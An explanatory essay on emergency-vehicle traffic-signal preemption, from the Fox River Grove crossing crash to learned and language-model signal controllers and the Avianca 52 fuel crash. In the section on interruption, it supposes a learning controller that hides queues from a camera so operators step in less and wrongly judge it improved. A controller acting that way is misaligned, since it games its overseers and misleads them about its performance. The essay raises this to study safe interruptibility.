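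The Netherlands has the same problem on a national scale. Dutch buses and emergency vehicles have long used short-range radio to request green lights. In 2024 the security researcher Alwin Peppels showed that an outsider could imitate these requests because the system could not reliably check who sent them. The authorities plan to replace it by 2030 with traffic lights that communicate over the mobile network. The long delay is understandable because the weakness affects equipment at thousands of roadside sites.

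A false request cannot normally produce two conflicting greens, because the yellow and all-red intervals and the conflict monitor still apply. It can still cause delays, disrupt signal coordination and, where the settings allow it, leave pedestrians less time to cross. To reduce these risks, a system can require each vehicle to prove its identity with a cryptographic key, reject messages that someone has recorded and sent again, and limit how long any one vehicle can hold a green. If each vehicle has its own code, the system can also record which vehicle made each request and when, which makes misuse by genuine crews easier to detect.

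Unlike roadside detectors, a central system can refuse a request made in an ambulance's name if the dispatch software shows that the ambulance is back at its station. This comes closer to testing whether the trip is urgent, though it depends on dispatchers keeping their records up to date. Central control also puts many signals under one computer system, so a break-in there could do more damage than a false request at a single junction.

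### The Detroit pilot

Detroit is testing current technology on a small scale. In September 2026 its fire department was about a third of the way through a 90-day trial around the Corktown district, with equipment from Haas Alert and Miovision. The trucks use satellite positioning, mobile data and cloud software to communicate with the traffic signals. CBS News' *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic* (2026) describes the system as intended for both fire and ambulance vehicles, but so far only a few trucks have it. The city pays nothing for the trial and will decide afterwards whether to buy the system.

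WXYZ's *When seconds count* reports that earlier pilots in smaller cities cut crashes involving emergency vehicles by 70 percent and got crews to the scene 25 percent faster. It does not name the cities or give the number of crashes, so these figures are best treated as advertising until someone publishes the data. A 90-day trial with a few trucks can show whether the lights change on time, but it will include too few dangerous moments to show any effect on crashes.

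WXYZ reports that a truck can trigger the change to green from as close as 150 feet. At 30 miles per hour, it covers that distance in about 3.4 seconds, which is barely enough for a short yellow and all-red and leaves no time for the queue to move. This may not matter much if 150 feet is only the lower limit, but a system that regularly started so late would bring the truck to a light that had just changed, with cars still in front of it.

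Miovision's chief technology officer, Shobhit Jain, told FOX 2 Detroit that the goal is for the lights to be "always 90% accurate" (*Detroit Fire Department uses new tech that turns traffic lights green*). If he means that nine requests in ten produce a green on time, and each signal fails independently, a truck that passes six signals has a 53 percent chance of getting a green at all of them.

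## The Fox River Grove crossing collision of 1995

At 7:10 a.m. on 25 October 1995, a commuter train struck a school bus at a level crossing in Fox River Grove, Illinois, and killed seven of the 35 students on board. The bus had crossed the tracks and stopped at a red traffic light, with its rear about three feet into the train's path. Preemption was supposed to turn that light green in time for the bus to drive clear, but the light turned green no more than about six seconds before the train arrived.

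The fullest account is *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government. It found that the traffic signal equipment met its design standards and operated as intended. The problem was the timings, which two organisations had set separately. The Illinois Department of Transportation (IDOT) controlled the traffic lights, and the Union Pacific railway controlled the train detectors, warning lights and gates.

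### The junction and the bus

Algonquin Road runs north across two tracks and ends at a busy highway, US 14. In 1989 IDOT widened the highway towards the railway, which cut the space between them from about 80 feet to 45. The railway had warned that this was too close, but IDOT went ahead as planned and replaced the stop sign on Algonquin Road with traffic lights. The new stop line was 28.5 feet beyond the nearest rail, so the bus, which was more than 38 feet long, could not stop at the line and clear the track.

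The driver was a substitute who had never driven the route. She stopped before the tracks, opened the door and looked both ways. The traffic light beyond the crossing was red, but she drove over the tracks because she thought the bus had to reach a sensor on the far side to get a green. The regular driver and her usual substitute always waited on the near side for a fresh green because neither thought a bus would fit between the tracks and the light. They had not discussed this with each other or with school officials, and the route map did not mention the hazard.

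### The last 32 seconds

The railway's detection circuit began 3,080 feet from the crossing. When a train entered it, a microprocessor measured the train's speed, predicted its arrival and started the crossing's lights, bell and gates a set time before the train was due. At the same moment it sent a preemption request to the traffic signal. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence as follows, with approximate times:

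| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 32 | The train enters the detection circuit at 64 mph |
| 24 | The railway equipment starts the crossing warning and calls the traffic signal |
| 23 | Preemption begins with a flashing "Don't Walk" for people crossing Algonquin Road |
| 12 | The pedestrian time ends and US 14 gets a yellow |
| 10 | The train's engineer sounds the horn and brakes, 1,000 feet away |
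| 7.5 | US 14 turns red |
| 6 | The bus gets a green, with the train 600 feet away |
| 5 | The engineer applies the emergency brakes |
| 0 | The train hits the bus at about 60 mph |

The traffic signal may have turned green less than six seconds before impact. A recorder at the crossing should have logged the warning time, but it was faulty that day. When investigators later ran a train in the same way, the warning lasted only 21 to 22 seconds. From these tests, the NTSB estimated that the signal turned green two to four seconds before impact.

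The driver needed about 4.4 seconds, 2.6 to notice the green light and react and 1.8 to pull clear. If the tests are right, even an attentive driver who waited for the green would have been too late. This driver did not see the light change; students at the back were shouting about the train, and she looked up into her mirror. With the bus's radio on, she could not have heard the train's horn over the other noise at her seat until the train was about 100 feet away. The NTSB concluded that she might have moved in time if she had understood the warnings, which began well before the light turned green.

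### The timing rule

Preemption at a crossing has to finish three tasks before the train arrives:

time needed = time to end the conflicting green + time for the queue to clear the track + safety margin

The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Control for Railroad and Light Rail Transit Grade Crossings* (2023), part of the current federal manual, calls these right-of-way transfer time, queue clearance time and separation time. Queue clearance time includes the time drivers take to notice the green, as TxDOT's *Traffic Signal Phasing* states explicitly. During separation time, the track is already empty.

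Suppose a signal needs 12 seconds to end the conflicting green, the queue needs 10 to clear the track, and the engineer wants a margin of 4. The total is 12 + 10 + 4 = 26 seconds. Federal rules require the crossing lights to flash for at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. If the railway notifies the traffic signal when the lights start flashing and provides exactly that minimum, the override starts 6 seconds too late. The last vehicle is then still on the track for two seconds after the train arrives, even though every component works as specified.

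At Fox River Grove, Algonquin Road got its green 18 seconds after a preemption request, and the bus needed another 4.4 seconds, for a total of 22.4 seconds without any margin. The wait for the green could be as long as 21 seconds if the request arrived just after US 14 had turned green, because the signal held any new green there for a few seconds before ending it. A train with the minimum warning would then have reached the crossing before Algonquin Road got its green. NTSB thought this unlikely on the day of the collision, but a design has to allow for it. FHWA therefore instructs engineers calculating preemption times to use the conflicting vehicle movement that takes longest to end, and to assess pedestrian times separately.

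An engineer can fix a time shortfall by ending the conflicting green faster or by starting the signal sequence earlier. But if the crossing lights flash for longer, some drivers may not wait. In a 1991 study cited by the NTSB, University of Tennessee researchers observed 3,500 motorists at three crossings and found that most expected a train within 20 seconds of the warning. When the warning lasted more than 30 to 40 seconds, many took risks to get across.

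Advance preemption avoids this by sending the request to the traffic signal before the crossing lights start. In the illustration, the railway would send the request 26 seconds before the train arrives and start the lights 6 seconds later, so drivers would still see a 20-second warning. The railway would have to detect the train 6 seconds earlier, which at 70 mph means about 620 feet farther away. Only the railway can extend its detection circuit, but the road authority has to work out how much time to ask for. TxDOT's *Total Preemption Time* lists the parts of such a request in Texas, including separate allowances for equipment response and a buffer.

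Starting the two systems at different times creates a new risk. If the clearing green ends before the gates are down, more cars may drive onto the tracks and get stuck behind a red light. TxDOT's *Traffic Signal Preemption* describes a "gate down" circuit that links the end of the clearing green to the gates' position.

### What each organisation knew

IDOT's 18 seconds consisted of 12 for pedestrians, 4.5 of yellow and 1.5 with every direction red. Until October 1994, the signal included the pedestrian time only if someone had pressed the button, so Algonquin Road usually got its green after 6 seconds. IDOT then installed new controllers, which gave pedestrians a "Walk" signal with every daytime green on US 14 on weekdays. The 12-second pedestrian interval could now delay Algonquin Road's green when a train approached, even if nobody was crossing. In a 12-hour survey in May 1996, four pedestrians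 used that crosswalk.

The federal manual already allowed IDOT to shorten this interval for a train. IDOT's 1988 guideline recommended running the pedestrian time alongside the yellow and all-red instead of before them. Either step would have given the bus several more seconds.

On 11 October 1995, two weeks before the collision, Union Pacific turned the dial that set the crossing's warning time from 30 seconds to 25 to match its other crossings, and did not tell IDOT. The change shortened the warning for a 70 mph train by only about one second, from about 25 seconds to 24, though it looks like the decisive mistake. A train at that speed covers 3,080 feet in 30 seconds, and the equipment used about 4 of those seconds to measure the speed and nearly another to respond, so the warning could not exceed about 25 seconds even with the dial at 30. The warning for trains at 50 mph fell further,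 from 29 seconds to 24.

IDOT thought the number on the dial was a guaranteed minimum. Drawings from Union Pacific's predecessor had described the circuit as "3,080 feet, 30 seconds at 70 mph", and later ones gave 25 seconds for the crossing. The railway guaranteed only the legal minimum of 20 seconds and treated the rest as a buffer for variations in trains and track conditions. At the public hearing in January 1996, it presented drawings that stated the 20-second minimum, but IDOT's representatives said they had never seen those drawings.

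IDOT's program would have fitted a 30-second warning exactly, with 18 seconds of waiting and 12 of clearing green, though this may be a coincidence. The technician who set up the original signal in 1990 had no record of how he had chosen the timings. He said that he usually had a railway employee simulate a train, then checked that the light was green when the gates came down. This test shows whether the two systems are connected, but it cannot show whether the green comes early enough, because no train arrives.

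### Earlier complaints

Between January and September 1995, IDOT's contractor answered 12 maintenance calls about the signals at Algonquin Road and at Lincoln Avenue, the next crossing along. Some complaints were that Algonquin Road had no green light while the gates were down. The contractor made repairs where necessary and each time found the timing sequence operating as programmed.

On 18 September a pickup truck stopped in the same short space with its rear bumper over the track. The driver moved forward until he hit the vehicle in front, and a train struck the bumper. The local police chief suspected that the two signal systems were not working together properly and called IDOT and the railway. Their tests again found that both systems were working as programmed.

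The contractor had never checked the signal while 70-mph commuter trains were running, when the green would be shortest. After another call on 24 October he realised the time of day might matter, and he was at the Lincoln Avenue controller early the next morning. The police chief and an IDOT engineer were also watching the Algonquin Road signal from a parked car. They saw traffic clear the tracks before two trains passed, but the eastbound train had stopped at the station first. The next eastbound train, an express, hit the bus.

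When IDOT timed real trains in November, traffic on Algonquin Road had ten seconds or less to clear the tracks in 34 of 66 tests. A working recorder could have revealed the short clearance times earlier. NTSB concluded that the contractor might have recognised the actual warning times if staff had reviewed its records after the September collision.

The NTSB attributed the bus's position on the tracks to IDOT's failure to recognise the short space beyond the tracks and the short green signal, and to the school district's failure to identify hazards on its routes. It named poor communication between the road and rail organisations as a contributing factor. Illinois law already forbade drivers to enter a crossing without room on the far side, but nothing at the junction showed drivers how much room there was, and the substitute driver believed that her bus fitted.

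### Changes at the crossing

IDOT first closed the crossing. It later removed the 12 seconds of pedestrian time from the preemption sequence and lengthened the clearing green from 12 seconds to 17. It also put a stop line and traffic lights on the near side of the tracks and timed those lights to turn red before the lights beyond the tracks. This arrangement helps even if the preemption timing is wrong, because drivers who obey the near-side lights don't stop on the tracks.

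Staff of the Illinois Commerce Commission, which regulates the state's crossings, told the railway to set the dial to 45 seconds, and the Commission ordered a longer detection circuit of 3,594 feet. A train at 70 mph covers that distance in 35 seconds. If the equipment still needed nearly 5 seconds to measure and respond, the fastest trains would have triggered about 30 seconds of warning rather than the 45 set on the dial. That would still have been enough for 6 seconds of yellow and all-red followed by the 17-second green.

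### Recommendations and current practice

During the investigation, the NTSB urged every state to check its preempted signals near crossings. The states reviewed 3,360 signals and corrected 52, often by shortening the pedestrian time. The state-by-state list includes 24 adjustments in Illinois, 25 in Minnesota and 3 in Arkansas, which add up to 52. If that is the full count, the other states found nothing to correct in about 3,000 signals. Some of them may have checked only that each signal followed its program, as IDOT's contractor had.

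The final report recommended that railways and road authorities inspect crossings together and be required to coordinate any change to a crossing before making it. The NTSB also asked for compulsory recorders on new and improved installations, and for a shared glossary, because the two sides had used "warning time" to mean different things. It recommended that school districts identify the hazards on their bus routes. According to School Transportation News' *Reflection on Fox River Grove*, North Carolina responded by working with Edulog, its supplier of bus-routing software.

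The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that NTSB classified the federal response to the recommendation on recorders as unacceptable for several years. The Federal Railroad Administration's non-binding *Safety Advisory 2010–02* (2010) addressed the recommendation 14 years after the report. Progressive Railroading's *FRA to states* (2016) reported that the agency was again asking states to add recorders and to send traffic experts on the railways' monthly inspections. By then the country had about 5,000 crossings connected to traffic lights.

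The current federal manual covers much of what went wrong. According to FHWA, the railway must receive the traffic signal's timing parameters so that it can design its detection circuits to match them. The connection between the two systems must be fail-safe, and both the road authority and the railway must approve modifications to the crossing's traffic control system in advance. A joint team must study any significant change to traffic signals that might affect the crossing. But the manual describes regular joint inspections only as "a best practice", and the minimum warning is still 20 seconds. The Institute of Transportation Engineers is revising its own guidance to match the manual, and its *Traffic Signal Preemption Near Railroad Grade Crossings (MUTCD Update)* gave early 2026 as the expected date for a public draft.

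The manual also exempts maintenance and minor operational changes from joint review if they do not harm the operation of the system as a whole. Union Pacific could have described its dial adjustment that way, because the warning still met the legal minimum. The railroad would have needed to know that IDOT's signal already used 18 of the 20 seconds to see why even one second mattered.

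## Traffic signals controlled by machine learning

The signal at Fox River Grove ran a fixed program with timings that a technician had chosen. Many cities use adaptive systems instead, which recalculate the timings from live detector data. Three of the best known are designed to optimise different things.

SCOOT, developed in Britain in the 1970s, works like a live version of TRANSYT. Detectors upstream of each stop line count arriving vehicles, a model predicts the queues, and the program shifts the timings a few seconds at a time to reduce a weighted sum of delay and stops. SCATS, from Sydney, instead divides the green time so that competing roads are about equally busy, using detectors at the stop line to measure how much of each green the traffic uses. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, treats each approaching cluster of vehicles as a job to schedule. Each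 junction computes the schedule with the least total delay and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic it will release.

Engineers set these systems' limits, such as the shortest and longest green, and in SCOOT they can also give some roads more weight. Operators of SCOOT and SCATS can suspend the optimiser and impose a fixed plan. Preemption normally sits in the roadside controller, beneath the adaptive system, so a fire engine gets a green light regardless of the optimiser's output. Engineers can usually trace a red light to a weight, a limit or a measured flow, but this is much harder with a learned controller.

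### State, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program finds its own rule for choosing timings by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. At each step the controller receives a state, which is a list of measurements such as queue lengths and the current phase. It chooses an action, usually the next phase, and then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the controller to collect as much reward as possible over time. A simple reward might be

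r = −(aQ + bW + cE)

where Q is the number of queueing vehicles, W is the longest wait on any approach, E is the ambulance's wait, and a, b and c are penalty weights.

This approach has the same flaw as the weighted sum for a single junction, since enough queueing cars can outweigh the ambulance. It is also harder to check. With a formula for one decision, an engineer can calculate the weight at which the ambulance gets priority. A learned controller only approximates the best policy for its reward, so the engineer has to retrain and test it to find out what a new value of c does.

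The state matters as much as the reward. If no measurement in the state distinguishes an ambulance from a van, the controller learns very little from a penalty for delaying ambulances, because it cannot link the penalty to an ambulance being present.

### An emergency term in the reward

EMVLight (2022) was an early attempt to learn how to give emergency vehicles priority across a whole road network. It chose the ambulance's route as well as the signals, and used a different reward to train signals near the ambulance than those farther away. It was trained in SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle separately, and cut emergency travel time by up to 42.6 percent.

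*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) includes the emergency in both the controller's state and its reward. The state has a list of 16 binary values, one for each movement through a four-way junction (U-turns included), and a 1 marks a movement that an ambulance needs. A small language model, LLaMA-2-7B, fills in the list from a sentence such as "Ambulance approaching from North and going toward South." Every 30 seconds the controller picks one of eight phases, each allowing four movements.

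The reward subtracts five penalties. The penalties for departing from the usual order of phases and for changing phase abruptly each have a weight of 0.5. The penalty for neglecting the approaches with the most queue pressure has a weight of 0.7, and the one for neglecting those with the longest waits has a weight of 1.3. The emergency penalty has the largest weight, 2.0, and measures the mismatch between the open movements and the list.

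Suppose the ambulance needs one movement. If the controller commits to a phase that includes it, the other three open movements don't match the list, so the penalty is 3. If it commits to any other phase, all four open movements and the closed one the ambulance needs are mismatches, so the penalty is 5. Serving the ambulance therefore reduces the penalty by 2 points, or 4 after weighting, however long the ambulance has been waiting. The penalty for neglecting a long-waiting approach is the square of a difference in waiting times, so it keeps growing and can eventually exceed those 4 points.

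Payra and colleagues tested the controller on synthetic traffic at a single junction. The baselines included a deep Q-network, a standard learned controller, which they gave the same state and reward.

| Controller | Emergency wait (s) | Average wait, all vehicles (s) | Longest wait per approach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 91.15 | 108.23 | 231.47 |
| Deep Q-network | 29.55 | 86.29 | 121.78 |
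| SIGMA, main weights | 23.47 | 77.54 | 133.27 |
| SIGMA, no emergency term | 72.37 | 75.13 | 131.17 |
| SIGMA, all weights equal | 72.54 | 71.94 | 176.17 |
| SIGMA, emphasis on emergencies and fairness | 19.87 | 75.91 | 121.45 |

With the main weights, the emergency term saves an ambulance 49 seconds and delays the average vehicle by about 2.4 seconds. With equal weights, the reward still includes the term, but the ambulance waits as long as it would without it. A city could therefore buy a controller whose specification includes ambulance priority and see no reduction in ambulance waiting times. The weights in the last row of the table do better on every measure than the main ones, which suggests that even the designers had not found the best settings.

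Payra and colleagues compared SIGMA with a fixed-time baseline and a detector-driven one, neither of which had preemption. The results therefore don't show whether SIGMA would serve an ambulance better than the emitter already on its roof. The 30-second interval between decisions is a handicap, because an ambulance that arrives just after a decision may wait most of that time before the controller can respond.

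Payra and colleagues switched the emergency part off in their SUMO simulations of four junctions in Kolkata, so that the comparison with ordinary controllers would be fair. The shorter emergency waits therefore did not come from those simulations, although the abstract suggests that they did.

### A policy learned from recordings

Learning by trial and error on real streets would mean testing bad signal timings on ambulances. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) train their controller only on recordings. (Su was also the lead author of EMVLight.) The controller is a Decision Transformer, a network similar to those in language models. Given recent states and actions and a target for the total remaining reward, it predicts the action that would appear in recorded trips with that total.

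The recordings are of 5,000 simulated trips. A controller that forces an immediate green at every junction produced 70 percent of them. The rest came from random signal changes and from the same controller with random errors added. The reward for each five-second step is

r = (metres the ambulance advances) − 0.01 × (vehicles queueing) + 10 on arrival

One metre of progress offsets 100 queueing vehicles, so in theory this weighting comes close to strict priority. The results below are for a grid of 16 junctions.

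| Controller | Emergency trip (s) | Delay per ordinary vehicle (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time preemption | 142.3 | 12.4 |
| Immediate preemption | 98.7 | 18.6 |
| Trial-and-error learning (PPO) | 95.2 | 13.8 |
| Another method on the same recordings (IQL) | 99.4 | 12.8 |
| Decision Transformer, target 100 | 72.4 | 16.8 |
| Decision Transformer, target 0 | 88.6 | 11.3 |
| Decision Transformer, target −400 | 138.2 | 5.4 |

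Su and colleagues emphasise a 37.7 percent reduction in emergency trip time, measured against fixed-time preemption, the slowest baseline. Compared with immediate preemption, which is closer to what fire engines get on the street, the saving is 10 seconds, or about 10 percent. Everyone else may benefit more, as their delay falls from 18.6 seconds to 11.3.

A dispatcher can set the target according to the urgency of a call, without retraining. A cardiac arrest could get 100 and a less serious call −100. This is an advantage over a fixed weight because someone who knows about the patient judges the urgency, and the system can record that judgement. A second version adds a budget for the disruption to other traffic, though Su and colleagues tried only nine combinations of the two settings and call the results preliminary.

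The dial's units are puzzling, however. Under the published formula, an ambulance that travels 900 metres earns 900 points for progress alone, and the penalties for queues on this grid could not cancel that out on a quick trip. Yet the best recorded trips in the paper total about −200. Someone would have to establish what a target of 0 means before dispatchers used the dial.

Su and colleagues' travel time of 88.6 seconds is possible, even though it is shorter than the 120 seconds they give for an average trip with no red lights or congestion. The mistake is probably in the stated average, which assumes a trip of six links, the longest direct trip possible on this grid. Under their rule for choosing start and end points, direct trips average about three links, or 62 seconds at full speed.

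The ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time, show how much the results depend on the recordings used for training. When Su and colleagues trained only on the trips with immediate preemption, the emergency trip rose to 118.5 seconds, longer than under the controller that had produced those recordings. The network needs bad examples to learn what separates a high total from a low one. A city's own archive of preemptions would have few of them, since cities don't change their lights at random while an ambulance approaches. The method can avoid exploration during training only because the exploration was done beforehand in a simulator.

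Removing the target raised the trip time to 112.3 seconds, and cutting the network's memory from 30 steps to five raised it to 104.8 seconds. On a grid of 64 junctions, trips took 226.3 seconds when neighbouring junctions exchanged information and 258.1 seconds when they did not.

The simulator, LightSim, treats traffic as a flow between stretches of road and does not model how drivers react to a siren. It also switches signal phases instantly, with no yellow or all-red interval. Su and colleagues argue that these simplifications don't affect which controller does best. They found that four controllers, not including the Decision Transformer, ranked in nearly the same order in LightSim and SUMO.

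### When a lane closes

The state can include an ambulance as a position or a marked movement, but it has no place for other exceptions. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) presents T-REX, a test bed that blocks lanes at random places and times in SUMO. Simulated drivers learn of the incident from radio, road signs or apps, or by seeing it, and some change route. Those close enough to see it slow down. The disruption can then spread across the network, whereas many earlier tests confined it to one junction or road.

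No method was best on every measure. Controllers that learn separately at each junction trained quickly and did well in stable traffic, but their performance fell sharply when incidents occurred. Designs with a higher level that coordinates groups of junctions tended to perform better in large, irregular networks, but training them was slower and more complex.

Training with incidents did not help by itself. Earlier work had found that it did at a single junction, so the difference may be that disruption spreads through a network. Nguyen and colleagues found that controllers also need explicit information that an incident is happening. Otherwise a closed lane can look like a busy one, because both have long queues. A controller trained on normal traffic gives a long queue more green time, which does not help cars stuck behind a barrier.

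### A language model that revises the decision

*ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves an ordinary learned controller unchanged and adds a layer that can change its decisions. The controller's reward is the negative of the average waiting time, with no emergency term. At each step, the controller proposes a phase. A vision-language model, which turns images into text, then describes the camera view of each approach, which can show a barrier, and a language model summarises the sensor data. The language model receives both descriptions, the proposed phase, the traffic rules and a list of the phases currently available, and either keeps the proposal or replaces it.

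Software then checks that the language model's answer is on the list of permitted phases. If it isn't, the system retries up to a set number of times, then uses the learned controller's proposal. This prevents the language model from inventing a phase with conflicting greens or cutting a minimum green short, but it doesn't catch a phase that is permitted but wrong for the situation.

Pang and colleagues tested the system in TransSimHub, which adds rendered camera images to SUMO, on models of a four-way junction in Hong Kong and a T-junction in Massy, France. They had trained the controller without emergency vehicles. In Hong Kong, the added layer cut the average wait for emergency vehicles from 13.22 to 1.50 seconds, while the ordinary wait rose from 11.51 to 12.73. In Massy, the emergency wait fell from 12.27 to 2.53 seconds and the ordinary wait rose from 10.77 to 12.93.

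The 88.7 percent reduction in Hong Kong partly reflects a weak baseline. Ambulances there waited only 5.17 seconds under UniTSA, another learned controller, which has no information about ambulances. Under VLMLight, an earlier vision-based system, they waited 2.57 seconds in Hong Kong and 2.04 seconds in Massy, where it beat ReasonLight. As with SIGMA, no baseline used preemption.

The results for a closed road are more interesting because preemption cannot handle closures. Pang and colleagues blocked one approach in Hong Kong for 50 seconds. Compared with the learned controller alone, ReasonLight reduced the wait for ordinary vehicles from 20.51 seconds to 16.67 and the wait for emergency vehicles from 29.59 seconds to 6.13. The learned controller could still give green time to the blocked queue, whereas the language model had a description of the barrier and could choose a phase that moved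 traffic.

Each decision takes about four seconds, during which an ambulance travelling at 30 miles per hour covers roughly 180 feet. This delay is tolerable if the camera detects the ambulance from far away, but serious if the ambulance only comes into view at the last bend.

### Does a prompt encode context?

Language models make it easier to describe situations that the designers did not include in the signal controller's state. Deciding how to respond is harder, and ReasonLight uses a prompt to specify how to make that decision. Pang and colleagues tested three versions in Hong Kong, all with the same traffic rules and scene information.

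| Prompt | Emergency wait (s) | Ordinary wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 11.33 | 19.92 |
| With decision guidelines | 4.67 | 16.12 |
| With guidelines and reasoning steps | 1.50 | 12.73 |

The guidelines state priorities, such as serving an emergency vehicle where possible and avoiding blocked movements. These written judgements about what should count serve the same purpose as the numerical penalty weight in SIGMA, and the outcome depends on them just as heavily.

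A fire chief or a councillor can read a paragraph in a prompt and object to it, but most of them could not judge a weight of 2.0. The paragraph's effects are harder to predict, though. Payra and colleagues prove that small changes in SIGMA's weights cause only proportionally small changes in the trained policy, although the proof relies on mathematical conditions that a neural network may not meet. No comparable result covers a reworded sentence, so a city would have to repeat its tests whenever it edited the prompt or the supplier updated the model. ReasonLight also writes an explanation of each decision, which is useful to a reviewer but may not reflect what determined the choice.

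SIGMA gives its language model a narrower job that is easier to check. Each instruction has one correct list of zeros and ones, so Payra and colleagues could score seven models on 200 instructions by counting exact matches. That method would not work for a model asked to choose the best phase in a given situation. If the language model fails, SIGMA sets the whole list to zero and continues as though there were no ambulance, so a city would still need a separate preemption circuit.

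A cautious design would combine the two approaches. The language model would identify facts, such as an ambulance with its lights on or a barrier across a lane, and a fixed rule would determine how the signal responds. Engineers could test the model's output against labelled video and check the rule by reading it. The system would be less flexible in situations the rule's author did not foresee, but a traffic signal has only a handful of actions to choose from.

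Even a perfect description of the street would leave out the patient's condition. The dispatcher knows that condition and is therefore the right person to set the Decision Transformer's dial, although the dial's units are unclear.

### What a controller learns from being interrupted

A controller that keeps learning in service also learns from the times when people overrule it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the general problem of how to let a person repeatedly stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption. Roughly, they define a system as safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

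Their result depends on how the system estimates the value of its actions. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step they move that value towards a target, where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ a factor that discounts the future:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in s′)

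If the best action in the next state is worth −20, but an operator steps in half the time and imposes one worth −50, Q-learning still uses −20 (ignoring the discount factor γ). Sarsa averages the two to −35, so it lowers the value of the actions that led to that state. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it keeps exploring enough and interruptions do not become near-certain too quickly. Sarsa is not, but they made it so by updating it with an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

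At a junction, the distortion matters most when the controller's own behaviour triggers the override. For example, an operator might step in whenever a camera shows a long queue on the main road. If those interventions lower the reward, a Sarsa-type controller may learn to hold cars in side streets that have no camera. The operator would then step in less often and might conclude that the controller had improved.

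A signal controller near a fire station should expect fire engines to preempt its signals, and should keep the station exit clear. A policy that is optimal only without preemptions is therefore the wrong goal. The designer has to make the controller plan for emergency requests as part of the traffic, but not try to influence operators' corrections.

SIGMA is designed to keep learning during operation. The part that estimates values draws the next action from the controller's own policy, much like the repaired Sarsa. The part that chooses phases, however, learns from a log of past actions as if the controller had chosen them all, including a police officer's manual green if it were logged unmarked. Marking each override and excluding it from this part's updates would be a simple precaution. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a separate value for every state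 and action, which a neural network does not keep.

ReasonLight's learned controller stays fixed after training, so interruptions cannot distort it. Retraining it on logs that included the language model's revisions would reintroduce the problem.

### Simulation and the street

The results above for SIGMA, the Decision Transformer and ReasonLight all come from simulation. Their emergency figures are not comparable, because some cover waits at a single junction and others cover trips across a grid. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that learned signal control remained largely undeployed in real urban networks. The 2026 projects in Detroit and Richmond are installing preemption equipment but do not use a learned policy to control the signals.

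The evidence for Surtrac is better, though the system schedules traffic by explicit optimisation rather than learning by trial and error. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, its developers drove test routes before and after the change and reported that travel time fell by about 25 percent and waiting by about 40 percent. These figures cover ordinary traffic, not ambulances, but they come from real roads with real detectors.

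Pang and colleagues used rendered images, without the effects of dirty lenses or low sun. Payra and colleagues say their simulations leave out faulty measurements, communication delays and unexpected driver behaviour, among other things. SIGMA's reward does not include pedestrians' waiting time.

A city could first run a learned controller in the background, where it proposes phases while the existing system still controls the signals. Engineers could compare the proposals with what happened, especially around preemptions, without putting anyone at risk. The comparison would reveal missed ambulances and strange choices, but not how traffic would have responded to the new timings.

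If the proposals looked sound, the controller could take over ordinary traffic while the conflict monitor and conventional preemption stayed in place. Letting it handle emergencies as well would require far more evidence. Plano's average signal gets one preemption a day, so a 90-day trial at such a junction would include about 90 preemptions. Even if the controller handled every one correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent.

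## How air traffic control codes urgency

A fire engine's emitter alerts a traffic signal to an approaching vehicle but doesn't indicate how urgent the call is. In aviation, the people who know how urgent a flight is can state it with a fixed word on the radio or a short code in the flight plan, so controllers and software can act at once without asking for details. This works only if the crew pick the right word and everyone who handles the flight receives it.

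### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy airport and crashed on Long Island. Of the 158 people on board, 73 died. According to the NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), the plane had left Medellín with enough fuel to reach Kennedy, abandon one landing and fly on to Boston. But bad weather had slowed arrivals, and controllers put the plane in a holding pattern three times, for a total of 77 minutes.

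At each hold, controllers told the crew when to expect clearance to continue. These times are estimates, used mainly so that a pilot who loses radio contact knows when to begin the approach. The crew may have taken them for promises. During the third hold, the time slipped from 8:30 p.m. to 8:39 and then to 9:05. The first officer, who made all the radio calls, said "I think we need priority" only after that last change.

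The controller asked how long the plane could hold and which alternate airport it had. The first officer said about five minutes. He said the alternate was Boston, "but we can't do it now", because they would run out of fuel.

A second controller had been listening to help the first, but he missed that last answer from the first officer because he was starting to phone approach control. He told approach control that the plane could hold for five more minutes. He also offered to send it to its alternate if they could not take it, though the crew had just ruled that out. Approach control accepted the plane, and the call took 20 seconds.

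| Time | Handover | What the crew had told the controller | What the controller passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:46 | Regional centre to approach control | Needs priority, can hold for five minutes, cannot reach Boston, will run out of fuel | Can hold for five more minutes |
| 9:02 and 9:15 | Approach control to final controller, then to Kennedy tower | Nothing about fuel | Nothing about fuel |
| 9:24 | Tower back to approach control | Running out of fuel | Nothing about fuel |

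The first officer could have supplied the missing information himself, but his first call to approach control gave only the plane's altitude and the weather bulletin he had received. Approach control then handled the flight as routine, and at 8:54 turned it through a full circle to make room for other traffic. The crew thought they were getting special treatment, and at 9:09 the flight engineer said in Spanish, "They are giving us priority."

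At 9:23 the plane met a sudden change of wind and sank below its glide path. The captain could not see the runway, so he broke off the landing and told the first officer to tell the tower that they were in an emergency. The first officer confirmed a heading to the tower and added that they were running out of fuel. The controller replied "okay". The captain asked the first officer twice whether he had passed the message on, and both times he said yes. NTSB investigators thought the captain's English was probably too limited for him to notice that the first officer had not used the word "emergency".

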